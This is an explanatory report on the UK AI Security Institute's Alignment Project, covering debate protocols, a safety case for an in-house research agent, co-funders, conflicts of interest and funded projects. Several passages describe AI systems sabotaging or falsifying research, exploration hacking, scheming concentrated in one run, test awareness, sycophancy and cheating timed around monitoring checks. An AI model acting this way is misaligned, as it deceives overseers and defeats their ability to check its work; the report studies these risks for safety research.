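Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if its answer tends to agree with that estimate.
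2. The prover states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and offers a few subclaims to support its argument.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that its earlier estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses by the same amount. If the error was in the other direction, the prover pays.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two systems repeat the process on it for larger rewards.
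5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

Under these rules, the prover gains very little from obfuscation. Suppose it offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can give each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover repeats the tactic on that subclaim, the error shrinks to about 6 points. The prover gains substantially only if it can identify a probability that is clearly wrong, which it can't do here.

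The main theorem shows that an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Here d is the depth of the debate, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. The theorem also shows that for any prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that limits the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover gets right, plus a small error term. Against that estimator, a prover that is right half the time earns at most about half the honest prover's guaranteed minimum. A developer could therefore use the reward to tell whether training had worked.

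Another theorem covers equilibrium, where neither system can gain much by changing its strategy. If the honest prover's conditions hold for nearly all questions, it answers correctly at equilibrium with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε (epsilon) is an error tolerance. A smaller ε requires more computation.

The most demanding condition is stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4. Long chains of reasoning, in which any mistake ruins the conclusion, are much less stable. The estimator can get a correct argument of this kind rejected by casting a little doubt on every step. This makes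 the method less useful but not less safe, because it doesn't lead to bad arguments being accepted.

The protocol could still be impractical. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With four subclaims that factor is 4,096, but with ten it is more than a billion, so the prover has to break every problem into very few parts. Greater depth also shrinks the honest prover's guaranteed reward. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, that reward is 1/4,096 of the most the prover could win in the last round. That may be enough for a theorem, but training is noisy, and a developer might struggle to detect such a small signal.

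The first version of the proof also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is, given the others). Three authors who joined later, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error. The corrected paper is dated July 2026. UK AISI had asked in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its agenda, whether this was the right definition of stability, which proved a useful question for outside researchers. Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras work at Google DeepMind, and Irving was at the institute when he did his part. A frontier developer therefore already had people working on the method before any Alignment Project grant, which makes it harder to argue that the grants led to work that would not have happened otherwise.

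### Who could supply the evidence

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take a human one or two weeks. They then take out something like a research paper and reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might falsify its results. To prevent this, the company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, which here means giving correct answers. The company then has to defend four claims.

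UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offered grant holders cash, cloud computing credits and support from expert researchers. The project's website also mentions API credits, which pay for the use of commercial models over the internet. The project did not offer access to a developer's training process.

The company must first show that training has taught the agent to play the game well, meaning close to the equilibrium in the theorem. A theorist can prove that good players exist and need only a feasible amount of computation, but only the company can see whether its own training has levelled off. Even a plateau might be misleading because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying its best strategies so that training will not reinforce them. An academic with cloud credits could deliberately train a small model to do this and then test ways of catching it. One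 such test would freeze the prover and give the estimator extra training. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not holding back. The company would have to repeat the test on the model it wants to use. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any robust guarantee here "a major gap".

Next, the company has to show that the game rewards correct answers. Outsiders can do more for this claim than for any other. Theorists can try to prove that a short debate reaches the same result as an enormous one in which judges hear every possible argument and counterargument. They also need to ask whether the enormous debate would find the truth. A prover might define a word one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a judge who saw only one of them would miss the switch. Psychologists can study how often people misjudge the small claims that reach them without needing a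 frontier model. But training requires so many judgements that the company would use an AI system to imitate the human judges, and it would have to show that the imitation was faithful.

Experiments with AI debaters are harder for outsiders. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledged that methods like debate often need very large models before they show any effect, and that researchers had struggled to get good results from more than two turns of argument even with frontier models. It asked for experimental settings in which small models would be enough. Without such settings, an academic might spend a whole grant and learn only that small models are bad at debating.

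The third claim is that the agent will not become much less honest once the company deploys it. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training for this. Debates assess every answer and action, and the company regularly updates the agent with the results. Theorists can calculate how much harm could occur between updates, but everything else depends on how the company has set up its training, so the company must supply nearly all the evidence.

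Finally, the company must show that it can tolerate the errors that remain. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 of them is bad, and successful sabotage needs ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten in one run is roughly one in ten million. But a scheming agent might behave perfectly in 999 runs and save all its bad actions for one other run, with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the company to reset everything between runs and keep runs from coordinating with each other. Security specialists can estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take, but they need the company to tell them how the datacentre works and to stick to the rules afterwards. Buhl and colleagues also suggest regular outside verification, which the company would have to agree to.

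A grant can therefore pay for the theorems, the tests and a good deal of research on human judges, but each of the four claims also depends on facts about a particular company's model and how the company uses it. The institute's own staff could supply some of those facts when a developer lets them test a model, though testing a finished model is a poor substitute for observing its training.

Even a complete argument would cover only some uses of AI. Buhl and colleagues say it fails where a single error could be catastrophic, and that this will probably be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope a less dangerous system, which the company could safely use for alignment research, would help solve the harder problem.

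### Theory against experiment

Five of the eleven areas are mainly mathematical, as some of the project's advisers wanted. In statements that UK AISI published, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln argued for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that a solution has to be "robust to optimization pressure". Training pushes a model hard towards whatever earns a reward, including exploiting loopholes in the rules, and a capable model may find loopholes that its testers never imagined. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, pointed out that AI is an attractive target for attackers. A proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including those that nobody thought to try in an experiment.

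Theory also suits a funder in the institute's position because theorists don't need a datacentre or a developer's permission, and a good theorem still applies to newer models.

But its assumptions may not hold for any real model. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes "a significant gap" between how developers usually train models and the theories meant to describe that training. Theorists cannot fully explain why some batch sizes or learning rates, among the most basic settings in training, work better than others. The evidence that training could reach the equilibrium in the debate theorem is also thin. Buhl and colleagues cite a result about games simple enough to write out as a table, but note that their own game is not that simple.

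The institute replied that it never meant to rely on proofs alone. It wanted experiments to test the theorems' assumptions, and it included learning theory in the agenda partly to narrow the gap. This is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal. If a guarantee holds only when experiments confirm its assumptions, and those experiments work only on models weaker than the ones people worry about, the proof leaves some of the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

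Experiments have a related weakness. Researchers usually test oversight on tasks where they can check the answers, and those may be the tasks on which it works best. Debate has so far improved judges' accuracy mainly when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters had read. It has mostly not helped when debaters and judges had similar information, and overseeing a future system that is simply cleverer than its judges would be closer to that situation.

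A more serious objection is that the theory may take too long to develop. A year passed between the first version of the prover-estimator theorem and the corrected one, and developers can release several generations of models in that time. Buhl and colleagues argue that even if AI systems do most alignment research themselves, someone will have to judge their proposals, and a better theory of alignment would help. This is a good argument for starting early, but it only works if the theory is ready before developers begin to rely on those proposals.

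A commenter on the team's May post raised a different doubt. They did not expect debate to work out, but were glad it had led to problems that would be useful anyway. The team agreed that some of the results ought to be independent of debate, and added that writing the sketch had made them think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had realised. The best defence of an agenda with so many questions about one method is probably that some of the answers would be useful without it. Research on catching models that hold back, or on the mistakes human judges make, would help even a developer that never used debate in training.

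The history of debate favours mixing theory with experiment. The 2018 theory made debate look promising, but experiments in which people played the game exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Theorists then found rules that should defeat such arguments. In the summer of 2025, nobody had tested those rules. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* called for an experiment measuring how well prover-estimator debate worked with human participants, which a university could run without a developer's help.

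## July 2025 to February 2026: companies and foreign governments as co-funders

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, which exceeded the announced value of its two earlier schemes combined. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business) and several philanthropic funders among the first co-funders. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new money at £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Australia and three smaller organisations joined at the same time.

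Even the original sum was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's main backer, had put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But it was far less than the £59 million that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body, had committed to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA also joined the Alignment Project.

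### Who gave what

UK AISI lists 16 backers on the project's website, including itself. Contribution amounts appear to be public only for OpenAI, AWS and Canada.

| Type | Backer | Cash | In-kind contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | UK AI Security Institute | Undisclosed | Advice from its researchers |
| | UK Research and Innovation | Undisclosed | None announced |
| | ARIA | Undisclosed | None announced |
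| | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | Up to C$1 million | None announced |
| | Australian AI Safety Institute | Undisclosed | None announced |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million | None announced |
| | Microsoft | Undisclosed | None announced |
| | AWS | None announced | Cloud credits worth up to £5 million |
| | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Computing resources of undisclosed value |
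| Foundations and other philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Undisclosed | None announced |
| | Renaissance Philanthropy | Undisclosed | Help with administering OpenAI's grant |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Undisclosed | None announced |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million, enough to pay for about 12 of the 60 grants, which average at most £450,000 each. Microsoft and others contributed the remaining £6.4 million of the February increase, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no breakdown.

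The total is unclear because the government did not say whether the original £15 million included the cloud credits. It probably did not, since CIFAR described the credits as an addition to the fund in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). If they are additional and researchers use all of them, the programme is worth about £32 million, and OpenAI and AWS together provide a third of it. If the £27 million already includes the credits, OpenAI and AWS provide 39%. Including Microsoft's and Anthropic's contributions would raise the companies' combined share in either case.

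Unlike cash, AWS credits can only be spent on AWS services, not on salaries, and they probably cost Amazon less than their retail price. Anthropic's contribution is less clear. The government's launch announcement mentioned computing only from AWS, but Transformer and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* both reported that Anthropic would also provide computing resources. There appears to be no public record of Anthropic giving cash.

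The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that companies might receive venture capital in return for shares, while universities and nonprofits would normally receive grants. An investor could therefore profit from a funded company, so its money should not be counted as a donation.

The British government has not published its own share either, but the other figures give an upper limit. Canada's pledge was worth about £550,000 at the exchange rate in BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Subtracting that and OpenAI's money from £27 million leaves slightly less than £21 million. The government's share must have been lower than that if the £27 million includes any money from the remaining co-funders.

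### What Canada and Australia gained

Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects in Toronto and Alberta would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total. Extending all four projects would bring the cost to C$1.32 million, more than Canada originally pledged.

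In return, the Canadian teams got computing resources and expert support from the wider programme. CIFAR could also use the institute's existing competition, with its staff and reviewers to assess proposals. That is useful for a national programme as small as CIFAR's, which grew from 12 projects to 16. But three of the four project leaders already held CIFAR research chairs, and CIFAR already had a programme for AI safety research. Canada might well have funded some of this work anyway. If so, the coalition added more to the announced fund than to spending on alignment.

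Joining also suited Canada's politics. BetaKit reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was pressing companies to adopt AI quickly and did not plan to revive the previous government's AI bill. Funding safety research let Solomon support responsible development without imposing new rules on those companies.

Australia's gains are less clear. In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney, Charlton, the assistant technology minister, described an alignment project led by CSIRO, the national science agency, with support from Australia's institute and "our UK partners". The project studies how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected results later that year and argued that Australia needed more "sovereign capability" to understand such systems. The project is probably the Australian part of the Alignment Project, although Charlton did not name the fund.

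Australia also gained closer ties with the British institute, which matter because its own institute had only just started work. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to share research findings and information about frontier AI, and opened the way to staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Co-funding may have helped, but the British institute already cooperated with many foreign counterparts, and the announcement did not make the agreement conditional on money for the fund.

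### Why the companies said they joined

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch that it was urgent to better understand how AI systems work as they become more intelligent. John Davies of AWS emphasised the free credits, which researchers could use to run experiments and stress-test the safety of models. The February announcement includes no explanation from Microsoft.

OpenAI gave the fullest account. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, said that the money "complements our internal alignment work" and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions and approaches. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its own researchers are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, but that outsiders are at least as well placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's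 plans. It particularly wanted research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced AI.

This is a sensible reason to fund outsiders. If every alignment team depends on the same assumption and that assumption is wrong, they will all fail. But it also means OpenAI expected to keep the research closest to its products in-house. A grant to a theorist may be worthwhile because the theorist's ideas don't fit the company's plans, but that also makes the results less likely to affect the next model. Glaese's statement does not commit OpenAI to trying any of the funded methods.

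### Who chooses the projects

The institute's staff control the first stage, in which research sponsors judge the quality of the initial outlines. The sponsors also help shortlisted teams, as in the Challenge Fund. They do not sit on the panel that assesses the full applications, because the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias" towards proposals they had helped to write. The panel makes recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel decides which proposals to fund.

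When the institute announced the awards, it said "expert reviewers and a moderation board" had done the in-depth assessment. The moderation board may be the selection board under another name. There appears to be no public list of its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them work for a co-funder.

The seven advisers are much more visible than the people who decide which applications to fund. UK AISI asked them to guide the project's "direction and research focus", and the government wrote in February that they led the project. But under the published procedure, they have no vote on applications. They probably mainly influenced which subjects the project covered, though they could also have informally influenced the choice of grants.

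The funders' role is the most ambiguous, but the arrangements look more like a shared competition, in which several funders can pay for the winners, than a single pot of money. In its guidance for applicants, UK AISI allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. According to the clarification document, each funding agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the organisation that hosts the research. The institute also recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and that projects in general last six to 24 months.

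OpenAI has said it did not use this freedom. It wrote that its money would not influence the selection process but would allow the project to fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is fairly believable for the first round, since the institute had published its research agenda and closed applications months before OpenAI's grant became public. Anthropic and AWS had been co-funders since the launch, and they do not appear to have made similar public statements.

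### Conflicts of interest, ownership and publication

The clarification document has one sentence on conflicts of interest, in which the institute promises to consider them from the review of initial outlines onwards. The document doesn't define a conflict or say who must withdraw from a decision. The institute may have more detailed internal rules, but applicants and the public can't check them.

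Several advisers had ties that such rules should cover. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, sat on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. Sydney Levine was a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a co-funder but might use the research. Experts on frontier AI without such ties would be hard to recruit, and Kolter was already an adviser when OpenAI announced its contribution.

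The clearest case is LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the advisers. In its announcement, the institute highlighted LawZero's project and named Bengio as the founder, but did not mention any steps to keep him out of the decision. The grant may have been deserved, as Bengio is among the most cited researchers in AI. The institute could have removed doubt about his role by confirming that he took no part in the assessment.

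The rules on intellectual property are more favourable to outsiders. Grant holders own what they produce, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right on to others. In principle, the Project could let a developer use a funded method without buying it from the university. The licence is not exclusive, so it would not give one co-funder the sole right to use the method. These terms could help with uptake, although a company would still need a reason to use the method.

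A funder could most easily interfere at publication. When asked whether researchers would need permission to publish, the institute said any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of funding. It expected standard reporting rules for ordinary grants and extra concerns about commercial secrecy for projects with venture capital. It told applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results. There is no evidence that a company has delayed or blocked a paper, but a rule forbidding co-funders from doing so would be a much stronger safeguard than a case-by-case arrangement.

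### The chair of ARIA goes to Anthropic

In September 2026 a conflict of interest involving two of the co-funders, ARIA and Anthropic, became public. Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since its creation and had advised the prime minister on AI. He was taking a job at Anthropic that involved working with governments, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA.

In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called Clifford's two roles "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah noted that much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI, and asked the government what assessment it had made before agreeing that Clifford could stay. She also asked how ministers would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether they would ever consider a conflict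 too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions. Anthropic held that the two roles did not conflict, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Three days after the letter, Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA, saying that the new job should not distract from the agency's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). On 18 September the science minister, McDonald (2026), told the committee that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed in August that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would remain until 6 November under stricter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

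In this case, officials were prepared to rely on recusal to manage a conflict of interest for the head of a public funding body, and the arrangement lasted less than a week once it became public. Onwurah could challenge the conflict by naming the person, the two jobs and the decisions at risk, which nobody could do for the Alignment Project's selection board without knowing who sits on it. The case does not show that Anthropic influenced the Alignment Project. The institute had announced the awards more than six months earlier, and Onwurah's letter does not mention the project.

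### Are companies paying for research on their own products?

The best evidence that industry funding can affect results comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results about whether a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. A well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative.

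Research on universities and AI has mostly measured dependence on companies rather than bias in the results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that financial ties to large technology companies were common among computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Academics who want to study such models therefore often need a company's help, but neither finding shows how often that help changes their conclusions.

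The comparison with drug trials is only partly fair. A drug company often designs the trial itself, and its sales may depend on the result. Much of the Alignment Project's agenda is mathematical, and anyone with the right training can check a proof, whoever paid for it. Bias is more likely in experiments on commercial models. If a team needs a developer's credits to test whether that developer's model deceives people, it might choose a gentler test or delay an embarrassing result without anyone asking it to.

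Funding can also affect which questions people ask. The agenda is about how to make powerful AI safe, and none of its eleven areas is about whether companies should slow down or who should pay when their systems cause harm. The institute would consider governance proposals that fitted its priorities, but governance was not itself one of them. OpenAI's money came later, so it did not cause these omissions. A government body with a technical remit and no power over companies might well have written much the same agenda without any corporate money.

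Pooling the money can weaken the link between a company and the results. If the institute runs the competition, researchers don't need to please OpenAI, and OpenAI can't easily drop a project because it dislikes the findings. This is an advantage over a company giving a grant directly to a professor. But the protection depends on funders actually pooling their money, and the rules let them apply their own criteria, sign agreements and set different expectations about publication.

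The institute is also open to pressure from the companies, since it depends on them for access to models and, in OpenAI's case, for about a fifth of the fund. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the time that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is less than a thousandth of 1% of that, so losing the money would hurt the institute far more than giving it hurts OpenAI. There is no public sign that the institute has rejected a project to keep a co-funder happy, but outsiders would find such a decision almost impossible to spot because unsuccessful applications are private.

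The institute could make this easier to check by publishing who paid for each grant, the terms for publication and the names of any reviewers who withdrew. CIFAR has already disclosed who paid for the four Canadian projects.

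## February 2026: how 60 projects were chosen and what they study

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced grants for 60 of them, across eight countries, according to the UK government.

### Who did most of the rejecting

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an outline. UK AISI allowed them 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. It planned to send the results a week after the deadline. If it kept to that plan and most applicants used their full allowance, its research sponsors had about a week to read and judge nearly a million words of outlines, unless they started before the deadline.

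Applications had to meet all five of the sponsors' criteria. The research had to be relevant to alignment, feasible with the time and money requested, and more than a small improvement on existing work. It also had to be "actionable", meaning that it would produce something tangible and that the applicants could explain how it would reach people who might use it. The team needed the expertise and track record to deliver the project.

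Only 101 applications got through. Those applicants spent about a month revising their proposals with a sponsor, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full versions. The overall success rate was similar to that of the Systemic Safety Grants, but the rejections came at a different stage.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
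| Who made the shortlist | More than 150 outside reviewers | The institute's research sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27% at most) | 101 (under 13%) |
| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | Under 7% | At most 7.5% |

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute made the first-stage decisions in the Alignment Project, and at least 94% of the unsuccessful applications failed at that stage. The independent panel was therefore a weaker check on staff than it sounds, because it never saw most of the applications they rejected. It made sense to give staff this job, since a cryptographer, for example, can tell whether a proof is interesting but may not know whether it would help align an AI system. However, the institute gave no individual feedback to applicants it rejected at this stage. That was a missed opportunity for a programme that wanted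 to attract specialists from other fields, because many of them were probably writing about alignment for the first time and could have reapplied with a better idea of what the institute wanted.

The success rate at the second stage was probably high partly because more money arrived late. With the same average grant, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. OpenAI's contribution went to projects that had already passed review, so the reviewers had probably approved more proposals than the institute could afford.

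The institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, and the British government announced them on 19 February 2026. At least some teams knew earlier. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, Germany, published news of its grant on 10 February.

### Available or awarded

The institute awarded over £27 million to "over 60 projects" in the first round, according to an updated version of the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. This was unclear in February, when the institute and the government both described the £27 million as "available" for research and promised a second round that summer, so some of the money could have been for later grants.

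The later account is probably right. OpenAI wrote that its grant would pay for projects "in the current round", and the institute had told applicants in 2025 that all of the original £15 million would go to research proposals. "Over 60" may mean that the institute added a few grants after February, in which case the average grant was slightly below £450,000.

Teams receive their grant money monthly, in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop the grant or ask for some of the money back. A two-year project that started in the spring of 2026 would not receive its last payment until 2028.

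The figure probably excludes computing credits, since CIFAR described them as an addition to the fund. The launch statement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered up to £5 million of computing separately from grants, and Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also listed it separately. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, or Amii (2026), reported that two of its researchers would receive computing resources as well as their grants. Shared equally, £5 million of credits would be worth about £83,000 per project, but a team of theorists may need none.

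Grants varied widely around the average, from £50,000 to £1 million. The four grants funded by Canada are each worth roughly £90,000 for the first year, a fifth of the average. The grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will pay five researchers to work full time for two years. An average grant would provide only £45,000 per researcher per year, so this one may well be larger. The institute named the British government department as its funder, so the recommended length of four to six months for projects with direct government funding was evidently not a firm limit.

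### What is known about the 60

The institute named all the grant holders and wrote that their fields included mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. But neither its announcement nor the government's gives the number of projects by country, discipline or type of institution. Announcements from the institute and the grant holders' own organisations identify at least ten of the projects. Five are in Canada, including two at the Vector Institute in Toronto, four are in the United States and one is in Germany. The table covers the eight whose subjects these announcements describe.

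| Question | Researchers and host | Main discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI system judge claims without pursuing goals of its own? | LawZero | Computer science |
| What rules and information would make AI systems behave well? | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economics |
| Can developers predict where training will end up? | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Physics |
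| How could training produce a catastrophically misaligned system? | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | Mathematical modelling |
| What data do AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, Stanford | Statistics |
| Can correction during use stop a model from learning to cheat? | Linglong Kong, Amii | Statistics |
| How likely are failures that ordinary tests miss? | Bei Jiang, Amii | Statistics |
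| How can researchers test models that notice they are being tested? | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, ELLIS Institute | Computer science |

These ten are not a fair sample. None is British, which probably reflects who publicised their grants more than who won them. But they suggest that the institute succeeded in recruiting people from outside the usual alignment groups, and that well-known universities did well. Stanford alone has three of the ten. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from its department of management science and engineering, describes two of them.

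None of the eight descriptions mentions a partner who works at a frontier developer. This is weak evidence that the projects have no such partners, since these notices usually name only the lead researchers, and some academics in this field also work part-time for companies. If the other 52 projects are similar, though, most teams will have to find an interested developer after doing the research.

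Some of the questions, such as Jiang's on rare failures, are easy to connect with developers' everyday problems. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a company that tests it with 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. But if people had a hundred million conversations with the model each day, the failure would happen about a hundred times a day. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

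The Tübingen project is closer still to what developers already do. It studies test awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a good result would prove little. The ELLIS Institute promises to release benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, recipes for deliberately training models to have it, and code for suppressing it. A company could add most of these to its existing tests without changing how it trains its models.

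The institute chose three other projects to illustrate the range of its grants. The grants were just beginning, so it described the teams' plans and reported no results.

### Scientist AI

LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system that helps people understand the world without trying to achieve anything in it. The grant supports work on two parts of the design.

The first is about training data. A language model learns by predicting text, and much of the text on the web is false, manipulative or self-serving. LawZero's "contextualization" system tracks where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. If a page claims that a vaccine is dangerous, an ordinary model learns that people write such sentences, and may later write one itself. A model that is also given the source, such as an anonymous post, could instead learn that a person with no known expertise made the claim. The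 hope is that this model will separate facts from opinions and pick up fewer bad habits from human writers.

The other part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, much as the prover and estimator divide the work in the institute's own research on debate. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow what they are doing. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker that doesn't pursue goals would have no reason to deceive anyone.

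The February announcement does not include a test of whether this works. An obvious test of the first part would be to train two models on the same text, including information about sources for only one, and compare how often they repeat falsehoods or behave manipulatively. The checker is harder to test, because a system may appear to have no goals only because the test gives it no chance to pursue them. Readable messages may not settle this either, because they could leave out some of what determined the answer, and two components that train together could come to use ordinary words in ways that people misread.

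To adopt the whole design, a developer would have to label its training data by source and reliability, and train its models differently from the start. The product would also be less marketable, because companies want to sell AI agents that carry out tasks, and Scientist AI is meant to have as little agency as possible. A company could more realistically keep its agents and use something like LawZero's checker to examine their plans before they act. That would require far less retraining, but the company would still rely on an agent whose goals it could not verify.

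The institute wrote that the project "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems". That is a strong claim for a design whose main parts are still under study. For now, Scientist AI is better treated as a promising alternative to current methods.

### Rules, incentives and forgetting

Bergemann and Morris are economists who work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of which rules will lead people with their own interests to produce a good result, as when a government designs an auction so that bidders reveal what a licence is worth to them. Information design is the study of what each person should know when the rules are fixed. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will apply both to AI systems.

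One part of the project is a model of how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates. For example, an assistant that learns what a user likes becomes more useful, but it may also learn to tell the user what they want to hear.

The more unusual part is "memory design". A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer cannot do with an employee. Limiting memory might help deter cheating. Suppose a company secretly checks one in ten of an AI agent's sessions, and the agent could gain something by cheating. If every session looks the same to the agent, it has a 10% chance of being caught each time it cheats, so a penalty ten times as large as the gain is enough to deter it. But if the agent remembers earlier sessions, it might notice that the company never checks twice in a row. It could then cheat right after each check, and no penalty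 would deter it.

The same logic supports the proposal by Buhl and colleagues to reset an AI research agent between runs so that it cannot coordinate its sabotage. An economic model could estimate how much usefulness the company would give up by resetting the agent.

The project is mainly theoretical, and the announcement mentions no experiment. The team aims to develop a general framework for balancing capability against safety. Economists would count a set of theorems as a good result, but a developer would also need to know whether real models respond to incentives as the theorems assume. The agent in my example weighs a gain against a penalty. Current models may behave differently when a prompt is reworded, which makes it hard to say what they want, or whether they want anything. Testing the assumption would require experiments, which a university could run fairly cheaply with commercial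 models.

This project would require the smallest technical change of the three. A developer could limit what an agent remembers, or vary when it checks the agent's work, without retraining anything. The obstacle would be commercial. Customers like assistants that remember them, so a company might accept agents with limited memory for risky internal work long before it offered them to the public.

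### A more predictable way to train

Silverstein and Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal settings during training to reduce its errors. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Two solutions might do equally well in training but behave very differently afterwards.

Training is like a ball rolling over a landscape in which height represents error. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball with friction. It rolls downhill and stops in a valley, and which valley it reaches depends on where it started and on many details of the training. Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps its energy and continues to explore. Its rules of motion make it spend most of its time where error is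 low. If it explores thoroughly enough, researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in any part of the landscape.

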